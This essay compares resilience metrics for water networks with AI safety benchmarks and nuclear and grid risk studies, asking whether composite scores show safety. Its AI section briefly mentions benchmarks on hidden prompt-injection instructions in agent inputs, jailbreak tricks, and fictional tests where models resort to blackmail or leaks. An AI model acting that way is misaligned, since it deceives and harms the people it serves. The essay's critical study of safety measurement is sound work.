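In 2017 the Oroville dam in California, the tallest in the United States, nearly collapsed. In *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?*, Eisenberg, Alderson and Seager (2019) drew several such curves of the event and found that the measured resilience changed with the period each curve covered and with whether the dam's function was to store water or to release it. If the function is storage, letting water out to protect the dam counts as a loss. They also concluded that the curves failed to represent the improvised actions that saved the dam.

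### Rules for combining scores

People who want one number for the whole system must choose how to combine the narrow measures. Suppose engineers score two water networks from 0 to 1 on each of the four functions. Network A scores 0.9 on anticipating, monitoring and learning, but 0.1 on reacting. Network B scores 0.7 on all four.

| Rule | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 |
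| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Pass mark of 0.5 on each | Fail | Pass |

A *weighted mean* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

M = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the weights add up to 1. In the table they are equal. This rule assumes a fixed rate of exchange between dangers, however bad one of them gets. Network A can raise its mean to 0.75 by improving its reaction score from 0.1 to 0.3, or by raising two of its good scores from 0.9 to 1. Its managers will naturally choose whichever is cheaper, and the town may still have no working repair crew.

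Adding makes sense for the risk sum R because each term is an amount of expected harm in the same unit, so it is clear how much a lower risk from one hazard offsets a higher risk from another. A monitoring score of 0.9 is not an amount of harm, and its weight usually comes from someone's judgement.

The *geometric mean* multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root:

G = (x₁x₂…xₙ)^(1/n)

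Under this rule, doubling one score makes up for halving another. If Network A's reaction score rose from 0.1 to 0.2 and its monitoring score fell from 0.9 to 0.45, its total would stay the same. Low scores therefore reduce the total more than they would under the ordinary mean, and a zero on any measure makes the total zero. However, the rule makes sense only if the scores have a true zero and 0.2 is twice as good as 0.1. That is plausible for the share of demand that a network meets, but not for an expert's rating on a five-point scale.

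Under the *minimum* rule, no other score can make up for the worst one. That is appropriate when an attacker will look for the weakest point, but it rates Network A no higher than a network that scores 0.1 on everything. The rule also requires a common scale, because whoever applies it has to know that 0.1 for reacting is worse than 0.2 for monitoring.

A *pass mark* for each measure doesn't require a common scale, so engineers can set one in hours and another in litres. Good results on one measure can't make up for failing another, and exceeding a pass mark brings no extra credit. A network that misses one pass mark by a minute therefore fails, even if everything else about it is excellent.

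Fifteen of the 59 water metrics combine several measures, and some use rules that are odd choices for safety. An indicator of earthquake resilience, for example, can include both a region's GDP per person and people's knowledge of the emergency plan, so wealth can offset ignorance of the plan. The formula that Leštáková and colleagues give for it squares the scores before taking their weighted mean, which rewards extremes. With equal weights, Network A would get 0.61 and Network B 0.49. Another metric scores each point in the network and drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging, which gives a fair picture of a typical street but leaves out the places most likely to run dry.

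Halekotte and colleagues object to the usual methods of combining indicators. The weights are often equal or arbitrary. Researchers often rescale each measure so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1, so a town's score can rise just because a worse town joins the comparison. Simple addition also makes each property's contribution independent of the others. A fast repair crew is of little use if nobody notices the burst pipe, but its speed still adds just as much to the total. They doubt that combining indicators makes sense unless the formula reflects how the properties interact. Composite AI safety scores require the same choices about how to weight, rescale and combine measures.

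### Passing every measure

A network that passes every measure may still have hazards that those measures don't test for. Learning is one example, since hardly anyone has designed a test for it.

Separate limits can also add up to more risk than anyone meant to accept. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one serious loss of water supply per century, and applies that limit separately to pipe breaks, power cuts, drought and contamination. A network that just passes all four tests could have four serious losses per century. To keep the total to one, the regulator would have to divide the limit among the causes, for example by allowing each one loss per 400 years.

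Separate tests may also miss what happens when several things go wrong together. A repair crew may restore supply within a day after one main bursts, and the pumps may work well on grid power. But an earthquake can break 20 mains, cut the power and block the roads on the same morning. Utilities can simulate some of these conditions. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *WNTR Overview Factsheet* describes the agency's software for modelling the effects of earthquakes, long power cuts and drought on a water network. The results still depend on which emergencies the analysts choose to simulate.

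### Officials have to decide

One objection to the cautious position is that officials must approve or reject a water network as a whole, so they need some rule for getting from many results to one answer. If they refuse to use a formula, they will weigh the results in their heads, where nobody can check the weights. A published formula may be crude, but it treats every town the same way and critics can challenge it.

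Supporters of narrow claims can answer that a *profile*, which lists separate results and states a limit for each, also gives officials a rule. The figures in this profile are illustrative.

| Function | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | 50 litres per person per day with any one pump out of service | 62 litres: pass |
| Monitoring | Sensors detect 95 per cent of burst mains within an hour | 97 per cent: pass |
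| Reacting | Crews restore supply within 24 hours of a burst | 30 hours: fail |
| Learning | None set | Not assessed |

An official can refuse approval, or grant it on condition that the town hires a second repair crew and repeats the test. With only a composite score of 0.8, the official would not have known what to ask for. The official can also see the blank for learning in the last row, whereas a composite would leave learning out.

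CERIS's *Resilience assessment of water distribution systems* (2026) summarises a similar method from Portugal. In her doctoral research, Joana Carneiro assesses six aspects of resilience, including robustness, preparedness and recovery, against reference values. Utilities start with a quick check of the whole system, then study its weak areas in more detail and choose what to improve. Carneiro applied the method to real networks. The summary gives no evidence on how they later performed, but it shows that a utility can set priorities from separate results.

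A profile still requires trade-offs. Somebody has to weigh money against danger when deciding whether the limit for repairs should be 24 hours or 12. But officials can set the limits before they know the results, which makes it harder to adjust the limits to suit a favoured project.

The weakness of the cautious position is that an official can approve a network without adequate grounds to call it safe. The profile supports four narrow statements at most. To conclude from them that the total risk is below some limit, the official needs an argument that these measures and limits are enough, which is the kind of side-claim that Bloomfield and Rushby want people to write down. Sometimes nobody can defend that claim, and the official has to decide anyway. A certificate that lists the limits the network met is then more honest than one that calls it resilient. Residents may still read either certificate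 as a promise that their water is safe.

### Has the field changed?

Some researchers now measure the neglected functions under narrower names. In *An Observability-Based Resilience Metric for Monitoring of Water Distribution Systems*, Leštáková and Pelz (2025) propose a measure for monitoring alone and demonstrate it on two test networks. They still call it a resilience metric, but they name the function it covers in the title. *A General Multicriteria Optimization Perspective on Resilience* (2026) treats resistance, speed of rebound, total loss and worst degradation as separate criteria. *RESMETRIC* (2025) presents a tool that displays many metrics for the same system side by side. In its demonstration, the system seemed to grow stronger through disruption on some metrics but not on others.

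*A Global Resilience Analysis-Based Benchmark Framework for Comparing Reliability Surrogate Measures* (2024) simulates only pipe failures, then averages six equally weighted indicators into a "normalized resilience score". It also averages results across the simulated failures so that rare extreme cases don't distort the comparison. That is reasonable for ranking design methods, but in certification those cases may account for most of the risk. In energy research, *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) finds that most whole-system measures are still closely tied to resilience curves.

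There is still demand for a single measure of resilience. Bi (2023), in *Why measuring infrastructure resilience is challenging?*, considers the technical, organisational and social sides of resilience all indispensable, and notes that a way to combine them is still being developed. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) notes that people sometimes still equate resilience with reliability or reduce it to redundancy. It calls for metrics that regulators can apply consistently across different kinds of infrastructure, but Todini's index doesn't yet allow a fair comparison even between two water networks.

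## Do AI safety scores measure safety, and can they be averaged?

AI safety scores have no agreed unit like the metre of pressure, which water engineers share even though they disagree about how to combine their measures. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had 13 open-source language models answer the same set of forbidden questions. One automated judge rated 97 per cent of the answers unsafe, while another rated 12 per cent of them unsafe.

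A report could present either figure as the models' safety score. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. If the separate scores lack construct validity, no rule for combining them can add it.

### What most benchmarks test

A safety benchmark is usually a fixed list of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* People often use chatbots in long conversations, but 68 per cent of the benchmarks test isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer. In 79 per cent, the main result is a pass rate. Only 36 distinguish severe harms from mild ones, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. In 81 per cent, the benchmark tests only for risks that its designers had already defined. The reviewers sorted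 the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as trends rather than precise measurements.

A pass rate can still be useful, but it leaves most of the risk sum R unknown, including how often users send such prompts and how bad the resulting harm is. Yu and colleagues call the result a proxy of a proxy, because the number stands in for a few scenarios, which themselves stand in for safety. In their example, a toxicity score falls by half, but nobody has shown that users' exposure to harm also falls by half.

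### Safety or general ability?

An early doubt about construct validity was that safety benchmarks might mostly measure a model's capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety scores with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the scores rose with capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. The paper also warned that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

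Later audits have made this finding more specific. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows instructions an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Only five models had AgentDojo results, so most of the comparisons use the other three benchmarks.

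Even within a single benchmark, the link between safety scores and capability depends on how the results are summarised. On R-Judge, models' scores on a general knowledge test had a rank correlation of 0.71 with their accuracy across safe and unsafe records. (A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.) The correlation was only 0.16 between knowledge scores and the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe. In a separate test of whether models would resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour. That correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models, so the original result may be due more to the choice of models than to their knowledge.

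AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, got the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks. It may have refused the tasks, or it may have lacked the ability to finish them. If it lacked the ability, anyone who replaces it with a more capable version will lose that protection.

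### Who marks the answers

Harmfulness has no answer key, so most benchmarks use another AI model to judge the answers. The judge works from instructions, a scale and a threshold for what counts as unsafe. Together these make up the *scorer*.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether the prompts or the scorer affected the results more. They took five well-known benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies, and paired each benchmark's prompts with each benchmark's scorer, for 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked that same answer, so any disagreement between the scorers came from the marking.

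Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompts. The two researchers call this suggestive rather than conclusive, because it held for only eight of the 13 models and the statistical test was borderline (p = 0.05). The comparison also treats each scorer as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the judge model, its instructions or the threshold matters most.

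The thresholds seem to explain the gap between 97 and 12 per cent. The harshest scorer, from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, counts almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe. The most lenient, from JailbreakBench, counts an answer as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details. Both definitions are defensible, but a certifier who sees only the percentage can't tell which one was used.

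Khan and Hadfield-Menell also used a test of construct validity that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. If two benchmarks both measure privacy risk, they should rank models similarly on privacy. Their privacy rankings should also agree more closely with each other than either does with its own benchmark's rankings for other harms. The table gives average rank correlations for five of the ten categories.

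| Kind of harm | Different benchmarks, same harm | Same benchmark, different harms |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Fraud scores pass the test, but privacy scores clearly fail it. A model's privacy ranking depends more on which benchmark was used than on the fact that the benchmark tests privacy. For example, scorers disagreed about answers that explain how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some marked any real explanation as unsafe, while others marked only usable instructions as unsafe.

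The good result for fraud is weaker than it looks. Only four of the ten categories passed, and fraud had the widest margin, at 0.03. Since the correlations for fraud are high in both columns, the benchmarks may be measuring a general willingness to refuse in every category. The analysis is exploratory, and it matches categories by their labels, so "privacy" may mean different things in two benchmarks.

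### A high score for always answering "unsafe"

A poor choice of formula can spoil a score even when the marking is fair. R-Judge contains 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe and 270 are safe. Its headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of two quantities. *Precision* is the share of the records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of the unsafe records that the model catches. In terms of counts,

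F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of unsafe records the model catches, FP is the number of safe records it wrongly labels unsafe, and FN is the number of unsafe records it misses. The safe records that the model labels correctly don't appear in the formula at all.

A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all 301 unsafe records but wrongly labels all 270 safe ones, so its F1 is 602/872, or 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 real models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97 per cent of the safe records, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 0.702 because it missed many of the unsafe ones.

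In general, if a share π of the records is unsafe, the program's recall is 1 and its precision is π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With 90 per cent unsafe records, the same program would score 0.95. A high F1 can therefore reflect the mix of records in the test rather than anything about the model. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this by averaging the share of unsafe records caught and the share of safe records recognised. It gives the program 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

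Statisticians had described this weakness of F1 years before. The weakness matters here because a developer might use the score to choose a model that monitors other agents. A monitor that flags everything would prevent harm by blocking work, like the factory press that stops ten times a shift, and its users would soon switch it off.

### Three rankings of the same models

The 18 models with results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm rank in a different order on each benchmark. The table shows four of them. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The R-Judge column gives the share of safe records that the model recognised as safe. The last column is a simple mean, added for illustration.

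| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.42 |

Mistral-Large is safer than Llama-3.1-8B by the mean score. That ranking may be right for a company whose agent reads emails from strangers, where hidden instructions are the main danger. But it is probably wrong for a company that expects its own users to ask for harmful things, since Mistral-Large did far more of the harmful tasks. The same mean can't rank the models correctly for both companies, because the importance of each column depends on the use.

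Correlations between benchmarks can also mislead when only a few models are tested. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly on R-Judge. The correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, it was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, whether positive or negative. Eighteen models is still a small sample, and they ran each model only once per benchmark.

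### Is there one trait behind the average?

HELM Safety, a test suite from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, averages results from five datasets into one score. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* using methods from psychometrics, the science of educational and psychological testing. They asked whether a single trait, the tendency to refuse dangerous requests, could explain how models answered.

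Four of the five datasets seem to target this trait. In three of the four, nearly every model passes nearly every prompt, with average pass rates of 92 to 94 per cent, so the models' scores barely differ. That is a serious defect in a ranking. It may matter less for certification, which needs good results, but a failure rate of 6 to 8 per cent hardly proves that a model is safe.

That left HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67 per cent. Stewart and colleagues analysed the answers of 81 models to 398 of its prompts with *item response theory*. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes a prompt is

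P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's level of the trait, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates models with more of the trait from models with less. A model whose θ equals the prompt's difficulty passes half the time. The formula is useful because different pass rates on two prompts don't prove that the prompts measure different things. One may simply be harder.

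The researchers held back a fifth of the results, fitted several versions of the theory to the rest and checked how well each version predicted the fifth they had held back. The best version with a single trait gave the actual results a typical probability of about 72 per cent. A version with three traits, one for each type of prompt in HarmBench, gave them about 77 per cent. The three types are direct harmful requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. (The percentages are converted from the paper's error measure, log-loss, which was 0.322 for the first version and 0.258 for the second.)

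Copyright differs most from the other two types. Whether a model can reproduce a song lyric depends largely on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with its willingness to explain a poison. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, using separate traits for the other two types still predicted better than using one, but only slightly, at about 76 per cent against 75. There is good reason to stop averaging copyright with the rest, but much less reason to split the other two.

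Suppose one model fails all 100 copyright prompts and passes the other 298. A second passes every copyright prompt but complies with 100 of the others, on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. Both score 75 per cent, although publishers would worry more about the first model and almost everyone else about the second.

Such an average can also suggest differences between companies that may not exist. After matching models from OpenAI and Anthropic on overall refusal, the researchers found 13 prompts on which they still differed. When the researchers matched the models separately on each type of prompt, only one of those differences remained. They are cautious about this result because they had only 21 models from one company and 11 from the other, and because the closer matching may have hidden real differences.

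The audit has other limits. Two AI judges marked the answers, and an answer passed only if both gave it full marks. The single-trait test also covered only HarmBench, not the HELM average. And an average doesn't strictly need to measure a single trait. It could combine different traits if someone could justify the weights in terms of expected harm, as in the risk sum R, but the simplicity of weighting every dataset equally doesn't justify those weights.

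### The same model inside different software

Most benchmarks test a bare model, but products usually wrap the model in a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools or memory, guides it through steps, or connects it to other models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. In the first scaffold, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the second, another copy of the model criticised its answer. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split each question into smaller ones, answered those separately and combined the results.

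When asked directly, the models gave safe answers 75.9 per cent of the time. The first two scaffolds each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as no real difference. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

| Benchmark | A safe answer | Direct | Change under map-reduce |
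|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoids a common misconception | 83.5% | −19.3 points |
| BBQ | Avoids a stereotype | 90.8% | −8.3 points |
| Sycophancy | Resists agreeing with the user's opinion | 33.8% | +0.4 points |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones | 74.5% | +8.4 points |

The 7.3-point loss depends on the mix of questions. TruthfulQA and BBQ contribute the most questions, so they weigh most in the total. If each row of the table counted equally, the loss would be about 4.7 points. With enough rows like the last one, map-reduce would appear to make models safer.

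Averaging over models hides even more. The average change of 0.4 points on sycophancy combines a fall of 16.8 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a rise of 18.8 points for Meta's Llama 4. A developer who relied on the average would expect almost no change and be badly wrong about either model. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in all the results, partly because large effects cancelled out. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1 per cent.

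It isn't clear how much of the drop in scores under map-reduce is a loss of safety. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when the model split a question into smaller ones, the answer options were mostly missing from them. Gringras put the options back in a test of 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ. This reversed between 40 and 91 per cent of the drop for four of the five models, but none of it for Llama 4. Real users seldom give a chatbot a list of options, so some of the drop probably comes from the test's format and would not occur in use.

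In another experiment, he put the same questions to five models with and without answer options. With options, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on sycophancy than Opus 4.6, scoring 57 per cent to 42. Without them, Opus did better, scoring 75 per cent to 60. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge marked the open ones, so the reversal may come from the marking as well as the format.

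Scoring answers with a program can also introduce errors. While testing commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on a set of factual questions. The program searched each reply for a standalone capital letter, so when a reply began "I can determine that", it counted the "I" as the model's choice. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. He found the error by reading the raw answers, after his elaborate check of how different statistical choices would affect the results had not revealed it.

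He tested models as they were in February 2026, in fairly simple scaffolds, and commercial scaffolds may behave differently. He also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. With Opus excluded from the results, the fall under map-reduce is still 5.6 points.

### How reliable is an average?

Even if different benchmarks measure different things, their average might still identify the models that are safer across the board. Gringras estimated how well it does so with a *generalizability coefficient*, a statistic that educational researchers use to find out whether students' marks would hold up with other questions and other examiners. Psychometricians call this property reliability, which here means the consistency of a score and not a machine's ability to do its job. In simplified form,

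G = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance between models that would remain whatever benchmarks and scaffolds someone used, and E is the variance in their averages that comes from the particular ones in the test. If G is 1, another set of benchmarks and scaffolds would rank the models in the same order. If G is 0, the ranking is an accident of the choice of tests.

Gringras estimates G at 0.251, so about a quarter of the variance in the models' averages reflects lasting differences between them. His figures imply that those differences have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of tests adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If one model's average is three points better than another's, the lead could easily disappear with different benchmarks. He calculates that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, instead of four of each, would raise G to about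 0.51.

But the 95 per cent interval around 0.251 runs from 0 to 0.879. The calculation needs a complete set of results, which only five models had. The interval comes from repeatedly drawing five models from those five, allowing repeats, and recalculating G each time. Some draws included the same model three times, and others included the best and the worst twice each, so the results varied widely. The estimate also depends on the data and method used. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 by a method that can include the sixth model, and zero if faulty runs that Gringras excluded are put back.

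The interval for G includes values close to zero, which would support the view that composite scores are worthless, and values of around 0.8 or more, which would support the view that they are dependable, so the experiment can't settle the argument. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite Gringras's work as finding near-zero generalizability, which is a firmer claim than the October 2026 version of his paper allows. Gringras concludes that a single composite shouldn't determine whether a model is released. This follows if the burden of proof is on whoever wants to rely on the composite, as it normally is in certification.

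A high G would not be enough to certify the models as safe. It would mean that their ranking is stable, which can be true even if every model is dangerous.

### In defence of benchmarks

Wang and colleagues say they expected their benchmarks to disagree and that this doesn't make any of them invalid. A blood test and an eye test will also rank ten patients differently, even when both work. Where two benchmarks targeted similar behaviour, they agreed fairly well. After adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with safety on a separate test whose prompts used known tricks for getting round a model's refusals. That result comes from 19 models and has an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, so the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

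This is a good defence of R-Judge as a test of spotting unsafe records, but it doesn't justify using R-Judge as a "safety score". It also doesn't cover privacy, where benchmarks meant to measure the same harm disagree about it.

Benchmarks also rank models more consistently at the extremes. Across the combinations of prompts and scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell used for ranking, Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest of the 13 models, and two models deliberately modified to stop refusing requests were always among the four least safe. A buyer can therefore use almost any of these benchmarks to rule out a model that will help with anything. Rankings were less consistent in the middle, where a model adapted for finance moved through nine places depending on the combination. People are more likely to need a benchmark to choose between two models in the middle than to choose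 between Gemma and a model with its refusals removed.

Standard suites address some of the complaints about scorers. *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry association MLCommons, packages hazard categories, prompt sets, an automated evaluator and a grading scheme together, and discusses how much the grades vary. If every developer uses the same package, different thresholds can't explain a difference between two models. But if the shared threshold is too lenient, every model will look safer than it is. This matters more to a regulator applying an absolute limit than to a buyer comparing models.

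Standard suites also make it possible to check the scores. Stewart and colleagues could do their audit only because Stanford publishes the mark for every answer in HELM Safety. Their methods need little computing and would work on any benchmark that published the same data. When a company reports only one percentage from a private test, critics have no individual marks to examine.

### Checking scores against real harm

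These audits compare scores with other scores, not with injuries, losses or any other harm to real users. Such comparisons can show that a score is unsound, but not that it predicts harm. For outside evidence, Wang and colleagues used simulated customer service, fictional blackmail and attempts to get around refusals, and they say these tests don't estimate harm in actual use.

Judging safety from a test score requires knowing, among other things, users' *exposure*, meaning how often they meet the situation in the test. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of real queries that fall in the category. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of benchmark requests about self-harm and 15.2 per cent of those about sexual content, a ratio of about seven. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, self-harm accounted for 5 queries in 10,000 and sexual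 content for 593. Multiplying gives an estimated failure rate, across all queries, of roughly 1 in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content, a ratio of about 800. (The paper prints a smaller figure for sexual content, but its own inputs give this one.) The method assumes that real queries are as hard to handle as the benchmark's, which is doubtful. It also ignores severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than a thousand about sexual content.

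Yu and colleagues tried to include severity in a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each gave inadequate answers 12.5 per cent of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for OpenAI's model, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59 per cent and Claude's at 3 per cent. The rate of inadequate answers is more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot, while the burden can help a health official with limited time decide where to start. Both figures depend on an AI judge that matched an expert's ratings on 77 per cent of 30 sampled answers. The burden also depends on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for help, and the researchers say it doesn't estimate how many teenagers come to harm.

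To test whether a score predicts harm, researchers would need to record harms among the users of several products, along with the number of conversations in which they could have occurred. They would also need to record each product's model version, scaffold and safeguards, because Gringras's results suggest that a score for the bare model may not apply to the deployed product. They would have to write down what the scores predict before looking at the harms. They would also have to allow for differences between users, since a product popular with vulnerable teenagers may have more recorded harms than a less safe product used only by accountants.

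They would also need many conversations. Suppose one product causes serious harm once in a million conversations and another does so twice. After a million conversations each, the better product could easily have the worse record by chance. After 20 million each, the expected counts are 20 and 40, and the difference would probably be clear. The largest AI companies have that much traffic, but they can rarely tell from a conversation what the user did next, so someone would have to link their logs to hospital, police or bank records without exposing the people in them.

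## Does the bundle cover every serious hazard?

Even a score that perfectly predicted the kind of harm it measured would not predict other kinds. Adding a test for another kind of harm fills one gap, but others may remain, and passing every test in the bundle can't show that it covers every serious hazard.

The total risk therefore has two parts:

R = L + U

Here L is the risk from the listed hazards, and U is the risk from unlisted ones. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and L is 1 in 20,000, the system is within the limit only if U is no more than 1 in 20,000. Evidence that U is this small has to come from outside the bundle, for example from how analysts drew up the list or from what has gone wrong since. Nuclear engineers have collected such evidence for half a century.

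### What the reactor studies missed

In 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review WASH-1400, the study in which Rasmussen's team predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that fault trees and event trees cannot be mathematically complete, and that analysts can only hope to show, with reasonable assurance, that what they left out is small.

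The reviewers couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure its factor-of-five margin of error was too narrow. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed. In a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, the NRC then announced that it did not consider the study's overall risk figure reliable.

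Some of the omissions made reactors look more dangerous than they were. Rasmussen's team did not account for operators' ability to improvise, as those at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did in 1975 when a cable fire disabled much of the emergency cooling. But the reviewers doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

Six months after the review, on 28 March 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The emergency pumps started, but the operators turned them down because misleading instrument readings made them think the reactor had too much water.

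WASH-1400 did include these dangers, which is a good defence of the study. It had named small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. But "human error" is a very broad heading. An analyst can easily add an operator who forgets to start a pump to a fault tree, but will find it much harder to foresee one who turns down a working pump for what seems a good reason.

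The accident at Fukushima in Japan is harder to explain away. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The owner had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that followed was about 14 metres high. It flooded most of the plant's backup generators, and three reactor cores melted.

The nuclear industry had listed earthquakes and floods as hazards for decades before the Fukushima accident. The NRC's 1975 summary of WASH-1400, a study of reactor accident risks, mentions both, and from 1991 the agency had plants look for vulnerabilities to fires, floods and earthquakes. Fukushima's safety planning included a tsunami, but one less than half the size of the one that struck. Risk studies also usually considered one reactor at a time, while the tsunami disabled the cooling of three.

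### Predicted and observed meltdowns

American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the world's for roughly 20,000. The table compares this record with the rate WASH-1400 predicted. It includes Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but not partial melts in early and experimental reactors.

| Record | Melts expected | Melts observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
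| American reactors | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| World, counting accidents | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| World, counting melted cores | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |

The American record of one melt in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with the prediction, but at 95 per cent confidence it is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000. In 1979 the same accident looked like much stronger evidence against the study, because Lewis and colleagues had counted only about 300 reactor-years for the largest reactors, and the predicted chance of a melt in that time was about 1.5 per cent.

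Comparing the prediction with the world figures goes beyond the study's scope, because it covered only American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. The last row also treats the three meltdowns at Fukushima as independent, which they were not. The record is slightly worse than predicted if they count as one accident and much worse if they count as three, though people who lived near the plant might reasonably prefer to count them separately.

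Some engineers thought WASH-1400 had overstated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that WASH-1400's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. It also found the study's error range too narrow by a factor of 13. Critics and defenders agreed that the calculation was much less precise than it looked, which matters when a certifier compares the result with a limit.

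### The N-1 rule and the Iberian blackout

Grid engineers use a simpler rule, the *N-1 criterion*, to decide which failures to cover. A power grid must keep working after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 single losses to simulate, but 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million sets of three. The rule keeps the number of simulations manageable by leaving out nearly every combination.

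On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. Planners had considered the grid secure and found no violations of the N-1 criterion, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, reports in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that the system fully complied with its operating procedures at noon, 33 minutes before it collapsed.

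The cause was excess voltage. Voltage depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a heavily loaded power line absorbs reactive power on balance, while a lightly loaded one produces it.

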